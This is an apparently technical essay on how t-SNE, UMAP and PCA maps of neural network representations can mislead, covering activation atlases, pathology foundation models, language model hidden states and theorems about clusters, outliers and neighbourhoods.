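A map of dots shows which inputs lie together but not what they have in common. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, replaced the dots with generated images. They ran one million training images through InceptionV1, a classifier that had won a major image-recognition competition in 2014. For each image, they saved the activations at one random position in a chosen layer, then used UMAP to place these vectors on a flat map. They laid a grid over the map and averaged the activations in each cell. For each average, they generated an image by adjusting its pixels until the network's activations closely matched the average's direction.

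They also labelled each cell with the class it supported most. If h is the activation vector and s_c is the score for class c, they estimated the support as h · ∇s_c, where the gradient ∇s_c describes how the score changes as each activation increases. In a middle layer, the images resembled eyes, fur, water, fruit and printed text. The images in the cells that contributed most to "fireboat" resembled windows, cranes and water. In the last layer before the class scores, the images matched whole classes more closely.

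To see how the network distinguished grey whales from great white sharks, Carter and colleagues arranged activations horizontally by which of the two classes they supported more, and vertically with t-SNE. One generated image on the shark side suggested that the network used the same activations for a shark's teeth and mouth as for the red stitching on a baseball. When they pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network's classification changed to great white shark.

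They then tested ten patches of this kind on 1,000 images each. The patches changed the answer to the intended class in about two out of five images, and in about half when the researchers could choose the best corner and size. They also tried patches of random noise to check that the effect did not come merely from covering part of the picture. Changing the input and observing the output gives much stronger evidence than a map alone. The clue came from the horizontal axis, which measured support for the classes, not from the t-SNE layout.

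Carter and colleagues tested only one network, and not every comparison between classes produced a patch that worked. They also found that atlases of two slightly different networks were hard to compare, and that a badly chosen grid size could hide important features in the averages.

### Why late layers separate the classes

The most common map shows a classifier's last hidden layer, with a neat cluster for each class. Training largely explains these clusters. With two classes, the usual training objective gives each image a penalty of log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the correct class's score minus the other class's score. The penalty is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.13 when m is 2 and 0.007 when m is 5, so training continues to widen the gap even after the network gives the right answer. The scores are weighted sums of the last hidden layer's activations, so that layer has to place the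 two classes on opposite sides of a boundary.

The penalty depends only on the scores, whatever features produced them. One network might recognise malignant moles by their irregular borders, and another by the ruler that doctors tend to place beside suspicious moles. If both classify the images correctly, both must separate the classes in the last hidden layer, and their maps may look the same. Neural collapse is the extreme case, in which the activations for each class almost converge on a single point.

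Clear clusters in this layer therefore add little to what the accuracy already shows. Poor clusters are also hard to interpret, because a boundary in 512 dimensions can separate classes that overlap on a two-dimensional map. In Rauber and colleagues' CIFAR-10 example, the neighbourhood hit was only 53%, but the network classified 79% of the same images correctly.

Groups that a network was not trained to separate can be more informative, but they need a baseline for comparison. In *The Representation of Speech in Deep Neural Networks*, Scharenborg, van der Gouw and colleagues (2019) trained a network only to tell Dutch vowels from consonants. On a t-SNE map of the last of its three hidden layers, sounds such as "p" and "t" lay apart from sounds such as "f" and "s". The researchers took this as evidence that the network had learned categories that human listeners use. But these sounds also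 differ acoustically, so they might already form separate groups in the input or in an untrained network, as the MNIST digits did. Maps of the input and of an untrained network, coloured in the same way, would help to settle the question.

Maps of successive layers raise a similar problem. In *Exploring the Deep Feature Space of a Cell Classification Neural Network*, Webb, Lei and colleagues (2018) mapped each layer of a network that distinguished two types of white blood cell with 95% accuracy. The types were already well separated from the seventh layer on, so they inferred that some later layers were probably redundant. Training a shallower network would test this more directly. They also removed the image backgrounds before training so that the network could not identify cells from traces of the experimental set-up, a possibility that a map of class clusters could not have ruled out.

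### Hospitals on maps of tissue images

Pathology foundation models are networks trained on large collections of tissue images, and other programs use their representations for tasks such as classifying cancers. On a 2024 t-SNE map of these representations, the images unexpectedly grouped by the medical centre they came from. This is worrying because hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, and those differences have nothing to do with the patient's disease.

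The map prompted de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, to measure the problem in the original representations. They tested ten models on 2,000 small images covering five cancer types and five centres, and found each image's 50 nearest neighbours by cosine distance. Their "robustness index" is the total number of neighbours with the same cancer type divided by the total number from the same centre. For example, an average of 30 neighbours with the same cancer type and 40 from the same centre would give an index of 0.75. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74.

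A simple classifier could identify the centre from Phikon-v2's representations with 99.3% accuracy, but the cancer type with only 83%. The representations therefore contain information about the centre, but this does not show that the information affects diagnoses. To test that, De Jong and colleagues examined the errors of a classifier that labels an image by a vote among its nearest neighbours. For the two cancer types with images from all five centres, about a fifth of the neighbours that voted for the wrong type would come from the image's own centre by chance. With Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest such neighbours did.

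New t-SNE maps, coloured by cancer type and by centre, illustrated these results. The models that predicted cancer type best also tended to predict the centre best, so the researchers doubted that the models would be as accurate at new hospitals. A classifier trained on top of such a model could have clean cancer clusters in its last layer and still rely partly on staining. However, the error analysis applies only to classifiers that classify by a vote among nearest neighbours, and other kinds might ignore the differences between centres.

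*Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) also pairs t-SNE maps with an index derived from the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when points lie closer to their own group than to any other. In the maps, slides clustered strongly by centre for the model PLIP and were more mixed for the model KEEP. The maps make this difference easy to see, and the index allows comparison across many models.

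### Hidden states of language models

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer updates a vector, called a hidden state, for every token. *Language steering in latent space to mitigate unintended code-switching* (2025) examines two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, to stop them from switching languages by mistake. On PCA maps of the final layer, the hidden states for the same content in different languages formed a tight group for each language. A classifier using only the first principal component identified the language with 96% to 100% accuracy for every language pair.

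The classifier shows that the languages are separated, and the map also shows how the groups are arranged. Spanish and Russian are closer together than English and Chinese, but a few languages are only weak evidence that the models represent language families. The groups are unsurprising because the final layer is used to predict the next word, which depends on the language.

In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), researchers inserted each of 100 concepts into a model's hidden states at one of ten positions, then recorded the state at the last token of the prompt. They used k-means, an algorithm that divides vectors into a chosen number of groups around central points, to find the layer where the recorded states began to separate by position. Three-dimensional PCA maps showed the same change in all three model families, with points that largely overlapped in the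 layer before and formed ten distinct groups in the layer where separation began.

However, the k-means results were already above chance in the earlier layer, so it had some weaker structure that was hard to see on the map. Each point was an average over 30 runs, which removes much of the variation between runs, so the groups probably look tighter than they would with individual runs.

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had the model write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's hidden states and subtracted the average across all emotions to get a vector. They used k-means to divide the vectors into ten groups and plotted them with UMAP. One group included joy and excitement, and another included sadness and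 grief. For the 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, the first principal component correlated at 0.81 with pleasantness, and the second at 0.66 with intensity.

Sofroniew and colleagues call these results a "sanity check" and expect that much simpler language tools might produce a similar arrangement. Their stronger evidence comes from steering, or adding a vector to the hidden states while the model runs. They asked the model to choose between pairs of 64 activities and used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, as in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. The map is a convenient overview of 171 emotions, but only the steering experiment shows that the vectors can affect the model's choices.

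Successfully steering a model may confirm only part of the geometry suggested by its activations. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) moved hidden states along a line between anger and joy. Three raters, who did not know which text was which, agreed that the tone changed as intended. The arrangement of the emotions also suggested that a route through a neutral state would work better. When the paper tested this, the wording improved somewhat, but the raters did not find the text more coherent, and the paper calls the result inconclusive.

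### Maps of sparse autoencoder features

A hidden state usually combines many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to break it down into a small number of features from a long learned list. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) gives the two steps as

z = f(W_e h + b_e) and ĥ = g(W_d z + b_d).

The first step turns the hidden state h into a much longer list z, in which each entry is the strength of one feature. The second step uses z to build ĥ, a reconstruction of h. Training makes ĥ as close to h as possible while keeping most entries of z at or near zero. Researchers can then interpret a feature by finding the texts that activate it most strongly.

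Each column of W_d is the direction that one feature contributes to the reconstruction. On a map of these columns, each dot represents a feature, not an input. Features whose dots are close together may have similar directions, but they need not be active in the same texts.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses UMAP to study models that detect suicidal thoughts in text. It compares maps of models trained on different datasets to see how added training data changes the arrangement of risk-related features. The paper describes the maps as exploratory and does not use them to define the features. This caution is sensible because two UMAP maps can differ for reasons unrelated to the models, such as the starting positions of the points.

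A single sparse autoencoder can have so many features that a map of all of them is hard to read. In *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) write that UMAP can show how the features are organised overall, but that dots overlap and neighbours on the map may be misleading. Their interactive tool therefore focuses on features related to selected concepts. These maps are easier to inspect, but they are less likely to reveal a concept that nobody thought to include.

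## When the clusters, gaps and outliers on a map are real

De Jong and colleagues also measured the grouping by hospital in the original representations, so they did not have to rely on their maps of tissue images. Many papers show only the map, and readers have to judge whether its clusters, gaps and outliers exist in the data. Mathematicians have proved that t-SNE shows clusters that are compact enough and far enough apart. But a map with clear clusters can come from data with hardly any, and a map can also hide clusters and outliers.

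### Data with well-separated clusters

Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, analysed early exaggeration, in which a factor α multiplies every p_ij. They assume that the data are already clustered, in the sense that any two points i and j in the same cluster satisfy

p_ij ≥ 1 / (10 n |C|),

where n is the number of points in the data and |C| the number in the cluster. A typical point's similarities add up to about 1/n. If it shared them equally among the members of its cluster, each would get about 1/(n|C|), so the condition asks for at least a tenth of that for every pair. The cluster's diameter on the map then shrinks exponentially until it is no larger than

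c h (α Σ p_ij + 1/n),

where h is the step size, c is a constant and the sum runs over the points in other clusters. The less similarity a cluster shares with the others, the tighter it becomes.

Two clusters could still shrink onto the same spot. Linderman and Steinerberger considered this extremely unlikely with a random start, but did not rule it out. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, did so under stricter conditions. By their definition, a map fully shows the clusters if every point is at least twice as far from the points of other clusters as from those of its own. Their theorem requires a number b for each cluster and a number γ for the whole dataset such that:

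- within a cluster, no squared distance is below b/(1 + γ), and each point has at least 51% of its cluster within a squared distance of b;
- between two clusters, every squared distance is at least (1 + γ log n) times the larger of their two values of b.

For 10,000 points and γ = 0.1, squared distances must be at least 0.91b within a cluster and at least 1.92b between clusters. By the theorem, early exaggeration then produces a full visualisation with a probability of at least 99%.

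In high dimensions, these conditions allow the centres of two clusters to be much closer together than the clusters are wide. Points from a Gaussian in d dimensions, with a variance of 1 in each, lie about √d from its centre. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the theorem requires the centres of two such clusters to be at least d^(1/4) apart. In 10,000 dimensions, the clusters would have a radius of about 100, and their centres could be about 10 apart.

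The proof also shows why the arrangement of clusters can be meaningless. As the clusters shrink, their centres hardly move from their random starting positions. The map then correctly shows which points belong together, but chance determines which clusters are next to each other.

Few practical maps meet the conditions of these theorems. With two clusters and 10,000 points, the theorem of Arora and colleagues requires an exaggeration factor well above 3,700, while the usual factor is 12. With γ = 0.1, a single pair of near-identical images in a cluster would violate the first condition. Their result also describes the map at the end of early exaggeration, not the finished map.

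Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, checked both sets of conditions on real data. Linderman and Steinerberger's condition failed for 23% of the pairs within clusters in a set of object photographs and for 48% in a set of handwritten digits. It also failed on the digits that Linderman and Steinerberger had used as their example. Such failures are expected at a perplexity of 30, because each point has appreciable similarity to only a few dozen others, so most pairs in a large cluster have almost none. Arora and colleagues' separation condition failed on every dataset it was checked on. t-SNE often separates handwritten digits well anyway, so the conditions, though sufficient, are not necessary for a good map.

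### Clear clusters from weakly separated data

Linderman and Steinerberger add that if clustered data produce k clusters on a suitably exaggerated map, then the data contain exactly k clusters. This result assumes that the data are clustered, so it doesn't justify using a map to infer that they are. Bergam and colleagues dropped that assumption and proved that nobody can infer the strength of the clusters from the map.

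Their proof uses the fact that t-SNE ignores any constant added to all the squared distances. If every squared distance grows by C, each exponential in the formula for the neighbour probabilities becomes

exp(−(d² + C)/2σ²) = exp(−C/2σ²) · exp(−d²/2σ²).

The factor exp(−C/2σ²) multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator, so it cancels. The probabilities and their entropy stay the same, so the same width σ still gives the requested perplexity. Both datasets therefore have the same p_ij, objective and possible maps.

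Suppose a point has two neighbours, at squared distances of 1 and 9. With a width of 1, their probabilities are about 98% and 2%. Adding 100 to both squared distances gives 101 and 109 and leaves the probabilities unchanged, but the distances grow from 1 and 3 to about 10.05 and 10.44. The second neighbour was three times as far away as the first, and is now only 1.04 times as far.

Giving each point an extra dimension of its own and moving it by √(C/2) along that dimension always produces such data. The squared distance between any two points grows by C, because each point's move adds C/2. In the example, every point would move by about 7.1.

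The effect on the silhouette score is large. For a single point, let a be its average distance to the rest of its cluster and b its average distance to the nearest other cluster. Its score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

and the score of a dataset is the average over its points. If all distances are 1 within clusters and 3 between them, the score is 0.67. After the addition of 100 to the squared distances, it is 0.04. Bergam and colleagues prove that this works for any dataset with a well-defined score. For any fraction, however small, there is an "impostor" dataset that has that fraction of the original score and exactly the same possible maps at every perplexity. They built one from gene-activity data on 2,638 blood cells, and its map was practically indistinguishable from the original's.

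The impostor keeps the order of every point's neighbours. If one scan is closer to a second than to a third in the original data, it is also closer in the impostor. A cluster on the map can therefore correctly show which inputs are closer to each other, but not by how much. The same map could come from scans that a network represents as a distinct group, or from scans that it represents as only slightly more similar to each other than to the rest.

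Ignoring a constant can also be useful. Independent noise in many dimensions adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance, about 2Ds² for noise of variance s² in each of D dimensions. t-SNE disregards this amount, so it can show clusters that the noise would otherwise obscure. Earlier researchers had pointed out this advantage, and Bergam and colleagues acknowledge it. Their maps of two Gaussian clusters looked much the same in 250 dimensions as in 4,000, where all the distances were nearly equal. But the added distance may not be noise, and the map doesn't show whether it is. If a network represents each patient's scan as different from all others in its own way, the map leaves out most of what distinguishes the patients.

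Maps are also unstable when the points are nearly equally far apart. Bergam and colleagues took 200 points that were all equally far apart and changed the distances by at most about 1%. t-SNE produced very different maps depending on the changes. They also proved that every map t-SNE can produce can come from data whose distances are arbitrarily close to equal.

If PCA reduces the data before t-SNE runs, the constant no longer cancels exactly. This helps little, since in tests on two Gaussian clusters in 100 dimensions, very different degrees of separation still gave similar maps. The constant does not cancel exactly in UMAP either, but UMAP's map of the blood-cell impostor also kept clear clusters, though in different positions.

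### Clusters that a map hides

Adding a single point can erase clusters from a t-SNE map. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed both clusters clearly. When they added one point at the average of the others, the t-SNE map no longer showed two clusters, but the PCA map hardly changed. The same thing happened with 5,000 points.

This can happen because, in many dimensions, points are much closer to their average than to one another. If the data has 2,000 dimensions and each coordinate has a variance of 1, two points from the same cluster are about √4,000 ≈ 63 apart, but each is only about √2,000 ≈ 45 from the cluster's centre. A point midway between two clusters is a little farther than 45 from the points in each, but can still be the nearest neighbour of almost all of them. It then takes up much of their neighbour probability,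 especially at low perplexities, and Bergam and colleagues write that it "glues the clusters together".

The researchers found a weaker form of the effect in real text. A language model turned 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics into vectors of 1,024 numbers. The researchers then added 220 points, making each one by averaging ten random articles with the centre of a large group, to mix topics deliberately. This halved the silhouette score of the articles' positions on the map, measured with the topics as clusters.

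Ordinary data may contain few such points, although a blank page or a blurred image might have a representation close to the average. The last layer of a fully trained classifier is probably less vulnerable. If its representations have nearly collapsed onto their class means, every input is much closer to others in its class than to any point at the overall centre. General-purpose embeddings and earlier layers lack this protection.

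t-SNE can also miss clusters that nobody has tampered with. Yang and colleagues found five real or simulated datasets, with between 58,000 and 11 million points, in which high similarities were much more common within clusters than between them. They let t-SNE run for 10,000 steps, ten times the default. Three of the maps showed a single diamond-shaped mass broken into many small groups, and the other two looked like a ball and a tangle of hair.

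Varying the perplexity from 10 to 150 and changing the heaviness of the curve's tail did not fix the three smaller cases. An alternative algorithm reached a lower, and therefore better, value of the t-SNE objective on all three datasets, but still showed no large clusters. A different method, stochastic cluster embedding, showed the clusters clearly, although its maps had higher values of the t-SNE objective. In these cases, the objective itself favoured the fragmented maps.

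Some settings might still have worked. Arora and colleagues suggest a perplexity of roughly the expected cluster size, which would be in the thousands for some of these clusters. But Yang and colleagues report that very large perplexities merge everything into one clump. For large datasets, Kobak and Berens keep some exaggeration after the early phase, which Yang and colleagues did not test. In any case, many small islands on a map of a large dataset may be pieces of a few big clusters.

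### Outliers that join the crowd

t-SNE limits how far an outlier can appear from the other points on a map. Bergam and colleagues measure how extreme an outlier is by dividing the width of the empty gap between it and the other points by the diameter of those other points (or by 1, if the diameter is smaller). They prove that on a finished map with many points this number cannot exceed about 3.27, whatever its value in the data. In their experiments, the number on the map was seldom above 0.2, and some outliers ended up among the other points.

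t-SNE limits how far an outlier can sit from the other points on a map. A point's neighbour probabilities add up to 1 even if its nearest neighbour in the data is extremely far away, so every outlier is attracted to something. On the map, an outlier's similarity to the other points falls with the square of the distance. If it moves too far out, its map similarities become smaller than its similarities in the data, and the attraction pulls it back.

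Bergam and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a random sample of 5,050 card payments that included 50 cases of fraud. All 50 were outliers by the researchers' definition. PCA kept most of them apart from the legitimate payments, but t-SNE mixed them in. On the map of news articles, adding 1,100 distant outliers did not noticeably weaken the topic clusters, because t-SNE fitted the outliers in around them. UMAP also suppresses outliers, and tends to put them deeper inside the clusters than t-SNE does.

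*Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless rates both methods as suitable for finding outliers, based on a study in which people identified outliers more successfully on t-SNE and UMAP maps than on alternatives such as PCA. The two findings may concern different kinds of outlier. The paper's outliers include points whose cluster membership is uncertain, which t-SNE can show by leaving them between groups. The theorem concerns points extremely far from everything else. A dot that stands apart on a map is therefore worth investigating, but the data may contain outliers even if the map shows none. Measuring distances between the representations themselves is a safer way to find inputs unlike anything in a network's training set.

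### Why people misread distances between clusters

Two clusters that are close together on a t-SNE map need not be similar. With a curve of width 1, a point at distance 5 contributes exp(−12.5), or about 0.000004, to the sum of neighbour terms, and a point at distance 10 contributes far less. Both contributions are practically zero, so the difference between these distances has almost no effect on how far apart t-SNE places the clusters. The size of a cluster on the map is also unreliable. t-SNE uses narrower curves where points are dense, so a compact cluster and a loose one can take up similar areas.

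Jeon and colleagues reviewed 136 papers on visual analytics, the design of interactive tools for exploring data, to see how often researchers overlook these limits. Of these papers, 75 used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP. Jeon and colleagues list seven tasks for which people use maps and consider t-SNE and UMAP suitable for three: finding neighbours, outliers and clusters. They consider PCA and multidimensional scaling better for judging distances between points, distances between clusters, the density of clusters and the separation of labelled classes. Researchers mostly chose suitable methods for the first three tasks, but they often used t-SNE and UMAP for the other four as well. About 44% of the papers gave no reason for the choice of method.

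The separation of labelled classes matters most for neural networks, because people often use these maps to show how well a classifier tells its classes apart. According to Jeon and colleagues, t-SNE and UMAP can show how much classes mix, but they exaggerate the distance between them. A wide gap between "benign" and "malignant" on a map is therefore weak evidence that the network separates the two by a wide margin.

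The review judged each paper by its method, not its settings, partly because almost none of the papers reported settings. It would therefore count comparing clusters on a t-SNE map as misuse even if the map started from PCA, which can make the large-scale arrangement considerably more accurate. The review also counted about half of the uses of PCA and multidimensional scaling as misuse, so the problem may be as much a general lack of care in choosing methods as a preference for t-SNE.

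Interviews with 12 researchers who use these maps suggest some reasons. Five had followed colleagues' recommendations, and one participant said, "My advisor recommended UMAP, and I used it without verification". Three used UMAP because they feared that reviewers would object to a less familiar method. Eight had adjusted settings by hand to get a map that was easy to interpret or attractive, with well-separated groups, and four did not understand what the settings did.

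Jeon and colleagues also asked eight specialists why published warnings had so little effect. Five blamed software libraries that make t-SNE and UMAP much easier to run than the alternatives. Two suggested that people naturally prefer well-separated clusters. The sample was small and not random, so the interviews can point to possible causes but can't establish how common each one is.

Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, studied 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business and found that misinterpretation was common outside visual analytics too. Researchers used maps both to confirm what they expected and to look for new hypotheses, which Cashman and colleagues warn can lead to biased or spurious conclusions.

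### The dispute over exploratory maps

The strongest criticism of these maps comes from Tara Chari and Lior Pachter, who argued in 2023 that t-SNE and UMAP are unreliable even for exploring data. According to Bergam and colleagues, Chari and Pachter presented systematic evidence from single-cell genomics, which uses such maps routinely, that the maps heavily distorted distances and often misrepresented neighbourhoods and clusters. Critics have compared the maps to art and to reading tea leaves, and some want researchers to stop using them.

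Lause and colleagues replied in 2024 that the maps are useful in practice. They do not defend every use, and Jeon and colleagues cite the reply's results as evidence that t-SNE and UMAP represent large-scale structure poorly. De Bodt and colleagues also accept that distances between clusters on such maps are not meaningful. The two sides therefore agree about much of the distortion, but disagree about whether the maps are useful despite it.

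De Bodt and colleagues think it is, partly because a map can reveal unexpected errors. For example, an unusually elongated shape may mean that someone has accidentally included the sample numbers as a feature. They also value maps for transparency, since few readers download a published dataset, but anyone can look at a map of it and question the paper's conclusions. They think it is inconsistent to criticise clustering algorithms less, because these also require subjective choices and discard even more information by reducing each point to a group label.

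De Bodt and colleagues' comparison with clustering is fair, but a table of group labels does not make readers feel they have seen the data in the way a map does. They acknowledge that a visual impression can be misleading and hard to overcome. They defend maps that are used with care, but the work of Jeon and colleagues suggests that many people do not use them carefully. A recent proof from the same group as "t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably" shows that any algorithm, however good, must misrepresent the neighbourhoods of almost all datasets if it draws them in a fixed, small number of dimensions.

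Using a map to explore data is easiest to justify when a wrong impression would do little harm. If a strange cluster leads someone to open 20 images and find a duplicate or a wrong label, the map has been useful even if it exaggerated the gap around that cluster. Using the map is much harder to justify when a paper relies on the gap itself, for instance as evidence that a network has learned a medically meaningful distinction.

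### Checking a whole map

Clusters that split, merge or disappear between runs with different seeds or perplexities need further investigation. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (Van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2025) gives an example from brain imaging. One UMAP run split a class of nerve fibres, placing it on both sides of another class, while a second run with the same settings kept it together. Before drawing either map, UMAP had computed neighbour links that connected the whole class, so the split came from the drawing.

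A cluster that appears every time t-SNE is run may still be weak in the data. An impostor dataset has the same possible maps as the original at every perplexity, so the exaggerated gaps in its maps would keep appearing however many times t-SNE was repeated.

If the inputs have labels, van der Hoorn and colleagues can test a perplexity without drawing a map at all. They treat the neighbour probabilities as links of different strengths and drop the weakest, which together make up 10% of the total. A point's precision is the share of its link strength that goes to points with the same label:

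precision = (strength of links to the same label) / (strength of all links).

A point's recall, in its strictest form, is the share of the other points with the same label that it links to directly. A looser form does not count another point as missing if the first point can reach it through a chain of links between points with that label.

They tried this on three well-separated clusters of 50 points each. At a perplexity of 2, precision was perfect but recall was very low, and t-SNE broke each cluster into many small pieces. At 68, precision and both forms of recall were perfect, and the map showed three clear clusters. At 80, precision fell to 0.92 because links had formed between two of the clusters, and at 149 it was 0.37. Real data may have no single best value. In a set of 19,029 nerve fibres in eight classes, the best overall perplexity was 606, but one class needed about 1,331 to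 hold together. At even higher values, other classes began to merge.

These scores help to explain why an expected cluster is missing. If the links within a class are weak, rearranging the dots will not bring it together, but if they are strong, the map's layout is at fault. However, the scores cannot detect an exaggerated gap, because they use only the labels and the neighbour probabilities, which do not change when every squared distance grows by the same amount.

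It helps to compare the t-SNE map with a PCA map of the same representations. If two groups are also far apart in the PCA map, the gap is probably large in the original space. Overlap in the PCA map is much weaker evidence that the groups are close. For example, Arora and colleagues show ten Gaussian clusters that PCA merges into one cloud and t-SNE separates. PCA is also worth trying when outliers matter.

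The most direct check is to measure the clusters in the original space, using the same layer and distance measure as the map. The silhouette score shows how large the gaps between clusters are compared with the distances within them. The share of each point's nearest neighbours that have the same label shows whether the groups are consistent, even if the gaps are narrow. If this share is high but the silhouette score is close to zero, the groups exist but the margin between them is small, as would be expected in an impostor dataset. Noise could produce the same combination. A large rise in the silhouette score after removing the directions of least variance would suggest that much of the distance between points was noise. Long, curved clusters can also have a low score despite clear gaps between them, because their ends are far apart.

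The clusters for these measurements should not come from the map. An algorithm that groups the dots by their map positions will find groups that look tidy there, so colouring the dots by those groups adds no evidence that the groups are real. De Bodt and colleagues recommend clustering the data in more dimensions than the map has and using the map only to display the result.

Even then, agreement between two methods may be weaker evidence than it seems. Linderman and Steinerberger showed that t-SNE's early exaggeration phase, with suitable settings, behaves much like spectral clustering, a standard method that finds groups in a network of similarities. They therefore warn against using one method to verify the other. If both start from the same neighbour probabilities, and those probabilities overstate the clusters, both results will too.

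## What one point on a map says about one prediction

A map can pass all these checks and still be misleading about a single point. People often use maps to explain single predictions anyway, for example by taking the malignant cases around a patient's scan as the reason for its diagnosis. This assumes that the scan's representation determines its position on the map, that the cases around it are also its neighbours in the representation, and that its position is related to how the network chose the class.

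### Placing a new input

t-SNE provides no formula for adding a new patient's scan to an existing map. According to *Self Organizing Nebulous Growths for Robust and Incremental Data Visualization* (2019), t-SNE and UMAP have to start again whenever someone adds data. The new run may also move the other dots, so the scan appears on a different map from the one people have already examined.

One way round this is to hold the existing dots still and move only the new one. Schulz, Hinder and Hammer (2019), in *DeepView*, describe how UMAP does it. Let v_i be the similarity between the new input and mapped input i, and w_i(y) the similarity on the map between dot i and a candidate position y. UMAP picks the y that minimises

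Σ_i D(v_i ‖ w_i(y)),

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The same approach works for t-SNE with its own similarities.

Parametric t-SNE, which van der Maaten proposed in 2009, learns a formula instead. A neural network g with weights θ turns each representation into a position, y_i = g_θ(h_i), and training lowers the usual t-SNE objective C by changing θ:

∂C/∂θ = Σ_i (∂C/∂y_i)(∂y_i/∂θ).

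Any later input can then go through g. However, because the same formula applies to every point, it may separate neighbours that would stay together if each dot could move independently. Kernel t-SNE places a new input at a weighted average of learned positions, with larger weights for more similar inputs. scvis, a tool for gene-activity data, trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses each input and then reconstructs it. It uses the two or three compressed numbers as coordinates.

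These rules can place the same scan in different positions. If a scan is equally similar to a benign group on the left and a malignant group on the right, a weighted average puts it in the gap between them, while t-SNE with the existing points held fixed tends to put it inside one of the groups. Whether the scan looks like a borderline case therefore depends on the rule.

### Neighbours on the map and in the representation

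An input that was on the map from the start can still have the wrong dots around it. Let N_k(i) be the k inputs closest to input i in the representation, and M_k(i) the k closest on the map. Neighbour recall is the share of true neighbours that the map keeps:

recall_k(i) = |N_k(i) ∩ M_k(i)| / k.

(Van der Hoorn and colleagues' recall was different, since it counted points with the same label.)

Suppose a map shows a scan and ten others, numbered from 1 (closest) to 10 by how close their representations are to the scan's. The three dots nearest the scan on the map are numbers 1, 4 and 10. Only number 1 is a true neighbour for k = 3, so recall is 1/3. If the nearest dots were 1, 4 and 5, recall would be the same, although the errors would be much smaller.

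Trustworthiness takes the size of the errors into account. It adds up how far the rank of each false neighbour exceeds k, which gives 1 + 7 = 8 in the first case and 1 + 2 = 3 in the second. The worst possible total is 18, when the nearest dots are 8, 9 and 10. Dividing by 18 and subtracting from 1 gives 0.56 and 0.83. For a whole map of n points, the formula is

T_k = 1 − [2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1))] Σ_i Σ_j (r(i,j) − k),

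where r(i,j) is the rank of j among i's neighbours in the representation, and the second sum runs over the false neighbours of i.

Papers usually report average scores for the whole map, which can hide a badly placed dot. Explaining a single prediction would require the scores for that dot. But computing them requires finding the dot's true neighbours first, and it is then simpler to show those neighbours without a map.

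Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling High-dimensional Backstage*, a survey of 133 papers on unreliable maps, describe distortion as inevitable because a flat map has so much less freedom than the original space. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2026), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, prove a precise version of this for neighbours. They treat the data as a graph, in which a line joins each pair of neighbours. For a chosen number α, a map preserves the graph if there is some distance r such that:

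- neighbours are less than r apart;
- points that are not neighbours are at least αr apart.

With α = 1, joining every pair of dots less than r apart recovers the graph. If α is smaller, some non-neighbours can be closer together than some neighbours.

An input may be a neighbour of many others that are not neighbours of each other. With α = 1, the dots for those others must all lie less than r from its dot and at least r from one another. A flat map has room for only five such dots. A smaller α makes room for more, but the number is still limited.

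Such crowding is typical. For ordinary straight-line distance and α = 1, Snoeck and colleagues prove that all but a fraction 2^(−n) of the graphs on n points need at least n/15 − 1/4 dimensions, which is about 66 for 1,000 points. When α is below 1, the required number grows only with the logarithm of n, but any fixed number of dimensions still becomes too small for almost all graphs as n grows.

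"Almost all" in the theorem means almost all possible graphs, weighted equally, and a typical one joins about half of all pairs of points. The neighbour graph of a trained network is much sparser and more orderly, so the theorem does not prove that any particular map is wrong. Sparse graphs are easier to represent in few dimensions, but if every point has the same small number of neighbours, most such graphs still need more dimensions as n grows.

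The result is compatible with Arora and colleagues' proof that t-SNE can show well-separated clusters. Snoeck and colleagues point out that Arora's proof concerns the overall clusters, while their own concerns local neighbourhoods. A map can put a scan in the right cluster but surround it with the wrong members of that cluster, and a viewer would take those neighbours as the explanation.

### When a small change moves the dot a long way

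Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, examine how stable a dot's position is. They define a rule f that places any input x while the existing dots stay fixed:

f(x) = argmin_y L(y; x).

Here L(y; x) is the part of the map's objective that depends on the new dot's position y. They call f a leave-one-out map because an original input that is removed and placed again with f should land in almost the same spot. This assumes that one point hardly affects the others, but Bergam and colleagues erased two clusters by adding a single point.

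The rule can jump, and the heavy tail of t-SNE's curve helps to explain why. Suppose a benign group sits at −5 on a line and a malignant group at 5, and a scan has a share p of its similarity with the benign group and 1 − p with the malignant one. Ignoring repulsion, t-SNE puts the scan where

p log(1 + (y + 5)²) + (1 − p) log(1 + (y − 5)²)

is smallest. At p = 0.5, the positions −4.9 and 4.9 are equally good, and the middle is worse than either. When p falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the best position leaps from one group to the other. The original SNE penalises squared distance instead, which gives y = 5 − 10p, so the dot would slide smoothly through the gap.

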